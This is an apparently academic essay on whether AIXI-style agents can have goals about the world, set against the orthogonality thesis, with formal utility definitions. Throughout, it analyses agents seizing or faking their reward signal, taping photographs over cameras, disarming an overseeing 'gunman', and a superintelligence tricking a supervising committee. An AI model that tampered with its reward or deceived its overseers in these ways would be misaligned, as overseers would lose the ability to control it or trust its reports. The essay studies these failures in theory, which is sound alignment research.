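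Armstrong describes an arrangement that could strengthen this argument, although he proposes it for human-level AI and not for AIXI. Someone with a gun to their head has the final goal of not getting shot, but they will do almost anything the gunman asks and put great effort into the details. Armstrong suggests combining both roles in one machine. One part measures progress towards some chosen goal and punishes the other part for falling short. The first part could also reward the second through an internal channel, as an employer pays a worker. The machine as a whole would then pursue whatever goal the first part measured.

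If this is right, perhaps we should attribute the goal to AIXI and its inspector together, since the pair's goal does change when the inspector changes the rule. But the pair pursues the inspector's goal only while the inspector remains in control. A threatened agent has a strong reason to disarm the gunman, and Armstrong says that the gunman need not be particularly intelligent. He recognizes a similar weakness in a plan to have a committee of human-level AIs supervise a superintelligence, which would fail if the superintelligence could trick or seduce any such committee. AIXI is about as likely to succeed at this as any agent could be.

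### Tests for having the same goal

Part of the disagreement arises because "the same goal" is vague. By Armstrong's informal definition, given in a footnote, something is an agent's goal if the agent brings about much the same result wherever it starts. An agent that always ends up making ice cream, for example, has ice cream among its goals. The table applies this test to two copies of AIXI and to an agent that actually wants paperclips.

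| Starting position | AIXI, paperclip inspector | AIXI, stamp inspector | Agent that wants paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal out of reach | Makes paperclips | Makes stamps | Makes paperclips |
| Inspector switches to the other product | Makes stamps | Makes paperclips | Makes paperclips |
| Signal easy to seize | Seizes the signal | Seizes the signal | Makes paperclips |

The result depends on which starting positions we include. If the inspector never changes the rule and the signal is always out of reach, the first AIXI makes paperclips wherever we put it and whatever tools it has, so it seems to have paperclips as a goal. Over the full range of positions, the only outcome that either AIXI reliably brings about is a high reward.

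In Hutter's model, the inspector belongs to the environment, so the inspector's rule is part of the starting position. An AIXI with a different inspector is therefore the same agent, and the second row is a fair comparison. The third row would be a problem even if the rule never changed.

We can also compare how the agents rank outcomes, which is how decision theorists usually represent what an agent wants. Suppose each AIXI is given two complete histories, one in which the agent fills the warehouse and collects a total reward of 10, and another in which it leaves the warehouse empty and collects 1,000. Both agents prefer the second. Because each scores a history by its total reward, they rank every pair of histories the same way. Any difference in their final goals would therefore never show up in a choice between known histories.

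A third way to identify a final goal is to see which changes the agent would resist. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to be murdered and can see that the pill would lead to murders. Similarly, an intelligent paperclip maximizer would refuse to adopt another goal because fewer paperclips would result.

Suppose we offer AIXI a lever that would make its inspector reward stamps instead of paperclips from now on. AIXI can make one item per step and has 1,000 steps left. The inspector gives a reward of 0.6 for each paperclip and would give 0.9 for each stamp. AIXI expects a total reward of 600 if it leaves the lever alone and 900 if it pulls it, so it pulls the lever. An agent that wanted paperclips would compare 1,000 paperclips with none and leave the lever alone. AIXI would have reason to resist only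 a change that reduced its reward.

All three tests support the view that AIXI has a single goal. The factory owner is right about what the machine will do while it cannot reach the reward signal, and that may be all that matters for running a factory. But an existence proof requires paperclips to be the agent's final goal, and the machine's behaviour cannot show this, because an agent that made paperclips only as a means to reward would behave the same way.

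### Whether any behaviour maximizes some utility

A more radical objection is that the question has no real answer, because we can describe any agent as having almost any kind of goal. In his draft, Armstrong remarks that if an agent makes only finitely many decisions, there is always some utility function that it maximizes. It is easy to construct one. Take any agent, and let $\pi(h)$ be the action it takes after history $h$. Then define the utility of a history as

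$$u = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action } a_t \text{ in the history equals } \pi(h_{<t}) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$. The agent maximizes this function perfectly just by doing what it would have done anyway. The same construction works for AIXI, for a thermostat and for a brick, whose policy is always to lie still. If everything maximizes something, then it may seem uninformative to say that AIXI's goal is reward.

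However, we have to know everything the agent would do before we can write down this sort of utility function, so the function can't help us predict anything. Saying that AIXI maximizes reward does help us predict what it will do. If we hear that the inspector will start rewarding AIXI for making stamps tomorrow, we can predict that AIXI will start making them.

The remark does not appear in the corresponding part of the published paper, where Armstrong distinguishes two ways an agent can have a utility function. The function may be descriptive, a formal summary of preferences the agent has for other reasons. Or it may be prescriptive, meaning that a programmer gave it to the agent and the agent acts on it. The function we constructed for the brick is descriptive. AIXI's sum of rewards is prescriptive, because AIXI uses it to choose its actions, and a different function would generally lead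 to different actions. We can read AIXI's utility function from its equation, though we may never be able to do the same for a person.

The objection does show that behaviour can be poor evidence about goals. If reward always equalled the number of paperclips, whatever the agent did, no observer could tell an agent that wanted reward from one that wanted paperclips.

The construction also fails to prove the orthogonality thesis, because it fits a utility function to a given behaviour, while a proof has to start with a goal and find a highly intelligent agent that pursues it. Even a brick maximizes some utility function, so the existence of such a function does not show that an intelligent agent could want paperclips.

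### An adviser outside the universe

The published paper also describes a theoretical agent that needs no reward signal. Armstrong imagines a supercomputer outside the universe, with as much computing power as it needs and a decent understanding of the laws of physics. It resembles the demon Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which could calculate the whole future. The supercomputer advises an obedient agent inside the universe that has some measurable goal, and Armstrong regards the pair as an "ultimate agent".

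To maximize paperclips, the supercomputer might calculate what would happen if the agent followed each possible list of instructions, count the paperclips in each resulting universe, and send the agent the list with the highest expected count. It would reject lists that have the agent tamper with the counter in the warehouse, because it would predict a high reading but few paperclips. A false image wouldn't change the count, because the supercomputer counts paperclips in its own calculation of the future, not through a camera.

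The agent and supercomputer together are a much better candidate for an existence proof than AIXI, because the supercomputer can score states of the world directly and works with one known description of the world, whereas AIXI has to consider every possible program. But whether the proof works depends on what the supercomputer counts. Armstrong requires only that the agent's goal be measurable. If the agent asks for the highest reading on the warehouse counter, the supercomputer will find the most effective way to fake the reading, and the pair will be a more powerful version of Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker.

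For the pair to have a world-directed goal, someone has to define a paperclip in terms of the particles and forces in the supercomputer's physics. Armstrong does not explain how to do this. It is probably possible in principle, since paperclips consist of particles. One could at least imagine a catalogue of every arrangement of matter that counts as a paperclip. Armstrong excludes goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, but even a very long catalogue would not necessarily cripple a computer with unlimited power.

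If the two parts of the pair reliably act as one, I don't think it is a serious objection that one supplies the intelligence and the other supplies the goal, since many ordinary designs have separate components for predicting and evaluating.

Armstrong later uses the same combination in a more realistic form. He imagines connecting an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI asks what each available action would lead to and picks the one that best achieves G. An oracle could perhaps exist inside our universe, but this argument also requires the AI asking the questions to already have the right sort of goal.

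### A super-agent that designs a buildable agent

Neither AIXI nor a supercomputer outside the universe could exist in our world, so both versions of the paper include a further step. Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like super-agent whose task is to design and train an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish the super-agent's goals. The super-agent would use its vast intelligence to find the most effective design. It doesn't matter that the super-agent is impossible, because a design that works will work no matter who discovered it. So if the super-agent would succeed, the AI it designs can exist.

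This reasoning looks sound if the super-agent wants paperclips. But suppose it is AIXI and receives a reward for every paperclip its creation makes. Some device in our world has to count the paperclips and report the number. AIXI could design a machine that builds factories, or one that takes over the counter, sets it to the highest possible number and guards it. It would choose the second machine for the same reason that it would use a delusion box, and it would choose much the same machine if its reward were for stamps. The super-agent's flaw therefore affects the agent it designs.

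The machine that guards the counter might have a goal about the external world. The counter sends its number to AIXI, so the machine could succeed or fail at keeping the number high regardless of what its own inputs showed. But this would not establish the orthogonality thesis, because AIXI would design a counter-guarding machine for almost any task. The machine also might not have a goal of its own, since AIXI would just as readily use one that just followed a long list of rules, provided it brought in as much reward.

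Armstrong also imagines a human society that spends a million years trying to design an algorithm with goal G. The people don't need to share this goal. In a footnote, he supposes that a powerful and truthful being promises them great benefits if they succeed and destruction if they fail. We could avoid the problem by employing AIXI on similar terms, with a judge who examines the finished design and gives a reward only if it really has goal G. If G is to maximize paperclips and AIXI can't deceive or overpower the judge, its best option is to produce a real paperclip maximizer, even though it cares only about the reward.

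However, this works only if a genuine paperclip maximizer is possible, since AIXI can't design something impossible. People who doubt that an intelligent agent can have a world-directed goal will expect AIXI to fail, and the thought experiment gives them no reason to change their minds. The judge would also have to distinguish an agent that wants paperclips from one that wants a high count, which is the distinction in dispute.

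Armstrong uses the super-agent partly to shift the burden of proof. He argues that opponents of the thesis would have to believe, for some goal G, that no efficient real-world algorithm could have that goal. They would also have to believe that a being with unlimited resources would fail to design such an algorithm, that the million-year project would fail too, and that neither reinforcement learning nor evolution could ever produce an agent with that goal. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, but he acknowledges that the later ones all follow from the first and merely illustrate it. The length of the list therefore adds little to the argument.

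Armstrong's most persuasive argument is that opponents would have to say a human society with plenty of resources and a strong desire to achieve G could not do so. He thinks this contradicts everything we know about human nature. The argument is good if people can have goals about the world, but the evidence for it comes from people and not from the theory of universal agents such as AIXI.

### Why the thesis could still be true

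AIXI's failure as an example of the orthogonality thesis does not refute the thesis, just as offering 105 as an example of a prime between 100 and 110 does not refute the claim that there is one (101 is prime). As Yudkowsky points out, the thesis can hold even if some designs are a poor fit for some goals, and the design that suits the goal of making paperclips may be nothing like AIXI.

The defender still has to find a better example. One of Yudkowsky's arguments is that there are so many possible minds that some probably have the goal in question. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible minds, and the claim that some mind has a certain property has that many chances to be true. He admits that this is extremely generic. It is also not a proof, because the property may be impossible, just as none of the infinitely many whole numbers is both even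 and odd. The case against AIXI does not show that world-directed goals are impossible, because it applies to agents that score their own inputs, and a different design might score something else.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* uses AIXI to make a different argument against the thesis. AIXI's performance depends on the universal Turing machine that runs its environment programs, and changing this machine can make AIXI behave arbitrarily well or badly. The paper treats the machine as a form of embodiment and concludes that intelligence and goals are not independent. But AIXI can be unintelligent on some machines without intelligent agents being limited to certain goals. One would need to show that the machines that make an agent intelligent also rule out goals such as making paperclips.

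AIXI's limitations may be more of a problem for the strong version of the thesis than for the weak one. According to Yudkowsky, the weak version is that some possible agent pursues the goal of making paperclips. The strong version adds that this agent need not be complicated, inefficient or twisted, and that the only difficulty in its thinking is working out how to make paperclips. If an agent needed a lot of extra machinery to care about real paperclips instead of its inputs, that might count as an additional difficulty.

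It is unclear how much this matters. The extra difficulty may lie mostly in specifying the goal, which is the designer's problem, and an agent that already had the goal might pursue it quite efficiently. The difficulty would also be much the same for any world-directed goal, whether human welfare or paperclips, so it gives us no reason to expect intelligent agents to be kind.

Yudkowsky also maintains that we can write formulas for agents with unlimited computing power that optimize any given goal. Such a formula would have to replace the sum of rewards in AIXI's equation, and Dewey proposed replacing it with a utility function over the agent's whole history.

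## Replacing reward with a utility over the whole history

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey keeps the rest of AIXI's design but replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function $U$ over the agent's complete history of actions and percepts. Dewey calls the resulting agent an observation-utility maximizer. Its percepts need not contain a reward, and if they do, the reward is just one more observation.

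### Dewey's agent and the tampering argument

For a lifetime of $m$ cycles, the two kinds of agent choose their actions as follows:

$$\text{Reward maximizer:}\quad a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{h} (r_1 + \cdots + r_m)\, P(h \mid h_{<k}\, a_k)$$

$$\text{Observation-utility maximizer:}\quad a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{h} U(h)\, P(h \mid h_{<k}\, a_k)$$

The sum runs over every complete history $h$ that could follow from the history so far and the action $a_k$. $P$ is the probability the agent gives to that history, assuming that it will choose its later actions by the same rule. (This $U$ is a utility function, not the universal machine in AIXI's equation.)

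Anja Heinisch described much the same agent in a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose a human called Bob rewards AIXI by pushing a button. AIXI could get Bob to push it by furthering his goals or by threatening him. If Bob pushes the button equally often either way, the two histories contain the same total reward, so AIXI ranks them equally. A utility function over histories can rank the history with the threats lower.

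Ordinary AIXI is a special case of this agent. From this, Heinisch concludes that the utility approach is strictly safer than using rewards, but strictly harder, because somebody has to write $U$ before the agent starts.

An obvious objection is that the agent would tamper with its cameras instead of its reward. Dewey replies that tampering leaves evidence in the history, which a well-made $U$ takes into account. Suppose a robot whose task is to put a diamond on a tray considers taping a photograph of a diamond over its camera lens. The history would contain the commands that moved its arm, and perhaps camera frames showing an empty tray and the approaching photograph. A sensible $U$ would assign little value to any pictures of diamonds after that. Since the robot evaluates the taping and the resulting pictures together when it plans, it has no reason to cover the lens.

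The robot can plan to fool its camera only if it can predict that certain actions will do so, and those actions are part of the history. A $U$ that makes full use of the history can therefore account for any deception the robot could plan. Someone else might still swap the camera feed without leaving a trace, but the robot would not have planned that deception. The argument assumes that the agent can't erase or rewrite its history, which is true of AIXI by definition but may not be true of a physical machine.

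### Why Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker still cheats

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, like Dewey's, has a utility function written by its designer, yet it still uses the delusion box. This need not contradict Dewey, because that function depends only on the agent's observations, while Ring and Orseau's general definition allows a utility function to use the whole history.

In this model, leaving actions out of the utility function's input removes the only certain evidence of tampering, the action that programs the box. The box alters the very next percept, so the observations need not include frames of an approaching photograph. If the agent leaves the box alone and sees a diamond in one history, and programs the box to show exactly the same images in another, the two histories differ only in their actions. A function of the observations alone must therefore give them the same utility.

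Their argument works only if some series of observations satisfies the goal no matter what produced those observations. If $U$ also depends on actions, there may be no such series, in which case the argument no longer applies and there is no conflict with Dewey.

Allowing $U$ to depend on actions is not enough, however, because $U$ could still just count pictures of diamonds, and an agent that maximized it would fake the pictures. A designer couldn't solve this by listing forbidden actions, because a universal agent has to cope with any computable environment, and an action that programs a delusion box in one environment may open a door in another. $U$ has to reflect what the actions probably did, given everything that has happened since.

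### From a goal about the world to a utility over histories

There is a general way to build such a function. Let $w$ be a complete description of what happens in the world, including facts that never reach the agent. Let $u(w)$ be a score for that world, such as 1 if a real diamond ends up on the tray and 0 if not. Assume for now that somebody has supplied $u$, since finding a source for it is a separate problem. Then define the utility of a history as the expected score of the world, given that history:

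$$U(h) = \mathbb{E}[\,u(w) \mid h\,]$$

For any policy $\pi$, the expected value of $U$ is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_\pi[U(h)] &= \sum_h P_\pi(h) \sum_w P(w \mid h)\, u(w) \\
&= \sum_w u(w) \sum_h P_\pi(w, h) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[u(w)].
\end{aligned}$$

This is the law of total expectation, under which the average of the conditional averages equals the overall average. An agent that maximizes expected $U$ therefore also maximizes expected $u$, even though $U$ depends only on the agent's actions and percepts.

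The derivation requires $P(w \mid h)$ to be the same for every policy. This holds because $h$ includes the actions. Once we know everything the agent did and saw, we learn nothing more about the world from knowing its policy. If $h$ contained only observations, the probability would depend on the policy. A picture of a diamond is good evidence of a diamond if the agent works honestly, but poor evidence if the agent programs the delusion box, so no fixed function of the observations could give the right estimate in both cases.

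### The diamond example

Suppose the robot can choose between two plans. Honest work makes a real diamond with probability 0.8, and the camera correctly shows whether there is one. Faking the camera image always produces a picture of a diamond, but leaves a real diamond on the tray with probability 0.05. The reward agent gets a reward of 1 if the image shows a diamond. The history-utility agent uses $U(h)$, which here is the probability of a real diamond given the history.

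| Plan | What the agent sees | Probability | Reward | $U(h)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | A diamond | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest work | An empty tray | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Faking the image | A diamond | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

The reward agent expects 0.8 from honest work and 1 from faking, so it fakes the image. The history-utility agent expects $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$ from honest work and 0.05 from faking, so it works honestly. Both agents know the same facts and make the same predictions, and they differ only in how they score the last row.

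The camera doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it also shows a diamond by mistake in a tenth of the cases where honest work fails. The robot then sees a diamond with probability $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. After seeing one, it is only $0.8 / 0.82$, or about 97.6%, sure that the diamond is real. Its expected utility is $0.82 \times 0.976$, which is 0.8 again. The camera's errors make the robot less certain afterwards, but they don't change the expected utility of honest work.

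### Whether the agent cares about diamonds or about evidence

One could object that this agent's goal is still about its percepts, since it scores histories, which contain only its own actions and percepts. Perhaps its goal is only to have good evidence of diamonds.

We can test this by asking what the agent would choose. Suppose the tray is covered, the agent has done all the honest work it can, and it estimates the probability that the diamond is there at 0.8. If it lifts the cover, the estimate will rise to 1 with probability 0.8 and fall to 0 with probability 0.2, which averages 0.8, so the agent gains nothing by looking or by refusing to look. It also would not buy a forged certificate saying that the diamond is there, because the history would show that it had bought a forgery, whereas an agent that wanted its inputs to look right would buy the certificate.

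Now suppose the agent has time for a second attempt if the first one fails. Looking under the cover becomes valuable because the agent can use what it sees to decide whether to try again, which raises the chance of a diamond from 0.8 to $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.96$.

Any agent, including a person, has to choose actions using the information it has. Even the guard who wants the warehouse itself to be full has to look at the monitor. An agent that computes $U$ from $u$ still has a world-directed goal, because it can be 97.6% sure of success at the end of its lifetime and still have failed if there is no diamond, in which case $u$ is 0.

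The case is less clear if a designer has stored $U$ as a table of histories and numbers, with no $u$ in the machine. That agent would make the same choices, and we could describe it equally well as wanting diamonds or as wanting certain histories. An existence proof is therefore safer if it specifies an agent that uses $u$.

### Agents with no fixed lifetime

Dewey's agent lives for a fixed number of cycles. Wyeth and Hutter remove this restriction in the December 2025 version of their paper. Other researchers had already suggested particular utility functions for agents like AIXI, but Wyeth and Hutter believe they are the first to define a general class rigorously and to show how to define optimal policies for it. Their agent keeps AIXI's prior, written here as $\xi$, and follows the policy

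$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi, \pi}[\,U(h)\,],$$

where $h$ may be finite or infinite and $U$ can be any nonnegative function that is continuous. Continuity here means that the early part of a history nearly settles its utility. For any infinite history and any margin, however small, there is a step after which nothing that happens could change the utility by more than that margin.

Wyeth and Hutter give an example of what can go wrong without this condition. An agent can take action 1 at any step, and if it first does so at step $t$, it earns $1 - 1/t$, with no discounting. It earns 0.5 by acting at step 2 and 0.99 by acting at step 100. Whatever step it picks, it would do better to wait one step longer, but if it waits forever it gets nothing. There is no best policy, so no agent maximizes this utility.

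The utility function in the example isn't continuous. The history in which the agent waits forever is worth 0, but however long the agent has waited, it could still earn almost 1. Discounting solves the problem. If the agent multiplies a reward at step $t$ by $2^{-t}$, acting at step 2 is worth 0.125, acting at step 3 is worth about 0.083, and acting later is worth even less, so the best policy is to act at step 2.

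If the utility function is continuous, an optimal policy exists. Each step has only finitely many possible actions and percepts, so the set of all histories is compact. Together with continuity, this means that for any margin, there is a single step after which later events change the utility of any history by less than that margin. The agent can then find a nearly optimal plan by comparing the finitely many plans up to that step. As the margin shrinks, some sequence of these plans converges to a policy at least as good as any other.

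Continuity rules out some goals about the world, such as a goal that is met only if diamond production never stops. It can also cause trouble for ordinary goals. Suppose the agent wants a diamond to be on the tray on its first day. An inspector's report might change its estimate a year later, or a century later, so no early part of the history settles $U$. One solution is to score each step using the evidence available at that step, with discount weights $\gamma_t$ that have a finite sum:

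$$U(h) = \sum_{t} \gamma_t \, P(\text{diamond at step } t \mid h_{\le t})$$

This function is continuous because each term is fixed once its step has passed and the remaining terms have little total weight. If the prior's probabilities add up to 1, the law of total expectation applies to each term separately, so the agent still maximizes the expected discounted number of steps with a real diamond on the tray.

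### Histories that end

Probabilities in AIXI's prior do not always add up to 1. Some environment programs stop producing output, perhaps because they get stuck in a loop, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. For example, if only two percepts could come next, the prior might give one a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.3. The missing 0.2 is called the semimeasure loss.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret this loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. An agent that gets no further percepts can't act again, which seems a natural definition of death. They prove that for a reward maximizer, the loss is equivalent to a chance of entering a state where the reward is 0 forever.

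This makes the zero point of the reward scale matter, although adding the same number to every reward normally has no effect on what an agent does. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its true environment will avoid certain death if its rewards are between 0 and 1, and will seek it if all its rewards are negative, because death counts as a reward of 0. AIXI has to learn about its environment, and it becomes more confident that it is safe each time it survives a risk. It can never observe its own death, which would be the evidence against this view.

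Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the death reading with an environment that has two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. The weight of step $t$ is $2^{-t}$. An agent that always takes action 1 gets

$$\frac12 + \frac14 + \frac18 + \cdots = 1.$$

An agent that always takes action 2 has only a $2^{-t}$ chance of surviving step $t$, so its expected total is

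$$2\left(\frac14 + \frac1{16} + \frac1{64} + \cdots\right) = \frac23.$$

The safe action is better if death stops the rewards. But a goal about the world can also depend on what happens after the agent dies. Suppose the rewards stand for paperclips, and action 2 runs an automatic factory that would keep making two paperclips per step even if the agent died. Then the second policy is worth 2, and an agent that wanted paperclips would choose it. Wyeth and Hutter's definition allows for this because it assigns a utility to finite histories as well as infinite ones, and the utility of a history that has ended doesn't have to be the sum of its rewards.

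Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the semimeasure loss corresponds to death. They think it is just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance, since a program that stops making predictions may just be a poor predictor. The agent could then consider every way of distributing the missing 0.2 among possible continuations and use the one with the lowest expected utility. For discounted rewards that are never negative and can be 0, this gives the same value as treating the loss as death, because the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever.

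In the example with two actions, the rewards are always 1 or 2, so the worst continuation is a reward of 1 at every later step. The value of always taking action 2 then rises from 2/3 to 4/3, and the agent prefers it to the safe action. Two agents with the same prior and rewards can therefore make opposite choices because their designers interpreted the missing probability differently, and whoever writes $U$ also has to choose an interpretation.

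### How much a sum of rewards can express

Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected total of a number the agent receives. If this is right, Dewey's change may seem to achieve nothing, because a reward maximizer could already have any goal that $U$ could express.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between uncertain outcomes, where each outcome is a finite history. They use four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made famous. Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, you either prefer one or are indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence requires that if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin flip between an apple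 and chocolate to the same coin flip between a banana and chocolate. Continuity (a different condition from the continuity above) requires that if you rank three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

Preferences that satisfy these axioms are equivalent to maximizing the expected value of some utility function over histories. It is then easy to turn this function into rewards, by paying the agent for each change in utility:

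$$r_t = U(h_{\le t}) - U(h_{<t})$$

If the robot's estimated probability of having made a diamond rises from 0 to 0.3 and then to 0.8, it gets rewards of 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to 0.8. Taping a photograph over the lens doesn't change the estimate, so the robot gets no reward for doing so.

In this sense, every history utility is a sum of rewards. But the agent has to calculate these rewards from its whole history, whereas AIXI receives its reward as part of its latest percept. If a separate device did the calculation and sent the results to AIXI, AIXI would have a reason to take over the device. The agent's goal therefore depends on whether the rewards are part of its inputs, not on whether its utility is a sum.

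A reward is called Markov if it depends only on the latest action and observation. Bowling and colleagues also prove that preferences can be expressed by a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, exactly when the first four axioms and a fifth, Temporal $\gamma$-Indifference, all hold. The fifth axiom says that adding the same step to the beginning of two histories must multiply the difference in their value by a fixed factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on the added step. If the factor is 1, for instance, the agent doesn't care which of two equally likely histories has the extra step.

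The diamond robot can easily violate the fifth axiom. Once it has taped the photograph over the lens, seeing a diamond is no better than seeing an empty tray, so the factor for the taping step would have to be 0. But the robot could later remove the photograph and see a real diamond, which would be better than seeing an empty tray, so the factor can't be 0. A reward based on the latest step alone can't express this goal, because the meaning of an image depends on what the robot did to its camera long before.

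Other goals have the same problem. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by Abel and colleagues, proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can capture. In one example, the agent may take either of two actions in each of two situations, as long as it takes a different action in each. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examine tasks with several objectives, tasks where the agent should avoid risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. They find that Markov rewards can't express most of the tasks in each class.

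Some goals violate even the first four axioms, so a utility function over histories can't express them either. Suppose a company wants to make as many paperclips as possible without an expected loss. Plan A makes one tonne and breaks even, and plan B makes two tonnes and loses a million dollars, so the company prefers A. Now suppose a coin flip decides between each plan and plan C, which makes no paperclips and earns a million dollars. The mixture of A and C makes half a tonne on average. The mixture of B and C makes one tonne and breaks even on average, so the company now prefers the mixture with B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues make the same point with a more abstract example.

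*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that accepting the reward hypothesis excludes goals with values that can't be compared, as some philosophers believe justice and mercy can't be. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) regards the hypothesis as settled by the five axioms. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) is more cautious, because the result also depends on assumptions about what it means to have a goal. One is that an agent prefers one policy to another if it prefers the resulting histories from some point onwards, however much its preference changes before then. Researchers have not yet fully explored the alternatives to these assumptions.

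These exceptions probably don't matter much for the orthogonality thesis, which covers only "more or less" any final goal. Wanting as many paperclips as possible satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

### Writing the utility function

Unlike AIXI, the agent in Wyeth and Hutter's theorem has a place where a designer can put a goal, the utility function $U$. Every continuous $U$ has an optimal policy, and the designer can change $U$ without changing the prior or the planning. The theorem doesn't identify which of these functions are about diamonds.

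Finding a $U$ that makes the agent behave well is not enough. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a small grid in which a robot should push a diamond into a goal area. The robot sees only four nearby tiles, and it can stick a picture of a diamond onto part of its camera lens by visiting a special tile. If its reward depends on the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area, it gets the most reward by covering the lens with fake diamonds and then going to look at the goal area.

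Everitt and colleagues, who call Dewey's approach a history-based reward, point out an easy fix. The designer can reward the robot only if it takes one step up, then one step to the right, and then stops, which happens to push the real diamond into place. In general, if some fixed policy reliably performs a task, the designer can define a history-based reward that the agent gets only by following that policy. They admit that this has little practical use, since the designer might as well program the policy directly.

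This reward does little to support the orthogonality thesis either. It is the same kind of function that lets us describe a brick as maximizing its utility by lying still. The robot's goal is to take the two steps, so it would take them even if somebody had already removed the diamond. A $U$ derived from $u$ would instead make the robot look for another diamond or another way to get one.

A designer who can't calculate the exact expected value of $u$ might approximate it. This is risky because a capable agent will search for histories that the approximation overrates. Suppose the designer's $U$ accounts for taped photographs but not for holograms, and gives a history with a hologram a utility of 0.9 when the true chance of a diamond is 0.05. Honest work is still worth 0.8, so the robot builds the hologram. A commenter on Heinisch's post made this objection, warning that a superintelligent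 agent would be working "to drive a wedge" between the designer's best efforts and the best possible ones.

The objection is serious for anyone who wants to build such an agent, but less so for an existence proof, which only requires that a suitable $U$ exist, whether or not anyone could write it down. If $u$ is well defined and the agent has probabilities for each $w$ given its history, then the exact $U$ also exists. The agent can't raise the expected value of $U$ without raising that of $u$ by the same amount, because the two expected values are equal under every policy.

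The agent's goals then depend on the choice of $u$. Heinisch wrote that "we can just define" a utility function, but immediately called this the "really hard question", because the designer has to pick out and specify the things people care about. For example, nothing in AIXI's environment programs is labelled as a diamond. In *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, Alex Mennen started from Heinisch's agent and tried to define utility on the environment programs themselves.

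## Preferences over environment programs and learned models

Heinisch's agent scores histories, so its designer has to turn every preference about the world into a value for each sequence of actions and percepts. Mennen thought this gave the designer too little guidance. A utility function over histories can penalize actions that look like wireheading, but the agent would exploit any flaw in that rule, and the formula doesn't show how to write a flawless one. In the finished version of the proposal, *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions* (2012), Mennen instead scores what happens inside each environment program.

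### Mennen's variant of AIXI

An environment program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens in a hypothetical world, including events that never affect a percept. Mennen therefore defines the utility function on $Q \times A^m$, where $Q$ is the set of all programs and $A^m$ is the set of all sequences of $m$ actions. Percepts aren't a separate input because the program computes them.

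AIXI's formula seems to have no room for such a function, since it adds up the rewards outside the sum over programs. But every program in that sum outputs the same rewards, so moving the total inside the sum changes nothing. Mennen does this and then replaces the total with a utility $u(q, a_{1..m})$:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \;\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1..m})\,=\,e_{1..m}} u(q, a_{1..m})\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

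As before, $e_t$ is the percept at step $t$ and $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits. The programs in the last sum all produce the same percepts but may differ in everything else, and $u$ is applied to each of them separately. If the diamond robot tapes a photograph over its lens, the tray is still empty in nearly every program that fits the history, so a utility function based on the tray's contents gives the robot no credit for the photograph.

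Mennen concluded that with this formula "there is no danger of the agent wireheading". Heinisch, commenting as Anja, disagreed. She pointed out that Mennen's agent can always be rewritten as one that scores histories, by giving each history the average value of $u$ over the programs consistent with it, so the two formulas can express the same preferences. This is the total-expectation construction again, and Mennen corrected the weights in her first attempt. She liked Mennen's version because it matches how a designer would think, by first asking what could have produced the percepts and then judging that situation. But she thought it would prevent wireheading only if the designer could specify which combinations of programs and actions involve a delusion box.

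Mennen replied that AIXI already considers programs that imitate another program's communication with the agent while doing something else in the background. This is true, but it concerns prediction, and Heinisch had asked about evaluation. The agent may give the right weight to a program with a delusion box and still score it wrongly.

The designer doesn't need a list of delusion boxes if $u$ can recognize diamonds, because a program that fakes the picture has no diamond on its tray. But if $u$ searched the data the program was about to send to the agent, it would find a "diamond" in every fake image, and the agent would behave like Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker. Mennen's formula therefore allows a world-directed goal, but the choice of $u$ determines whether the agent has one.

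### Agents that live forever

The formula above is for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps. For longer lifetimes, Hutter had AIXI plan as if its life ended at some distant step, called the horizon, and moved the horizon further away as time passed. Mennen found this unsatisfactory because $u$ takes the complete sequence of actions as input, including those beyond the horizon. A moving horizon can also make an agent abandon its earlier plans.

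Mennen made the horizon infinite and found that an agent that can earn $1 - 1/n$ by acting at step $n$ may wait forever and get nothing. Wyeth and Hutter later illustrated this problem with the same numbers. Mennen too required continuity, in this case for the utilities of action sequences, and proved that the agent's policy is then optimal. If $u$ violates this condition, the agent can choose a policy that is within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value and follow it from then on.

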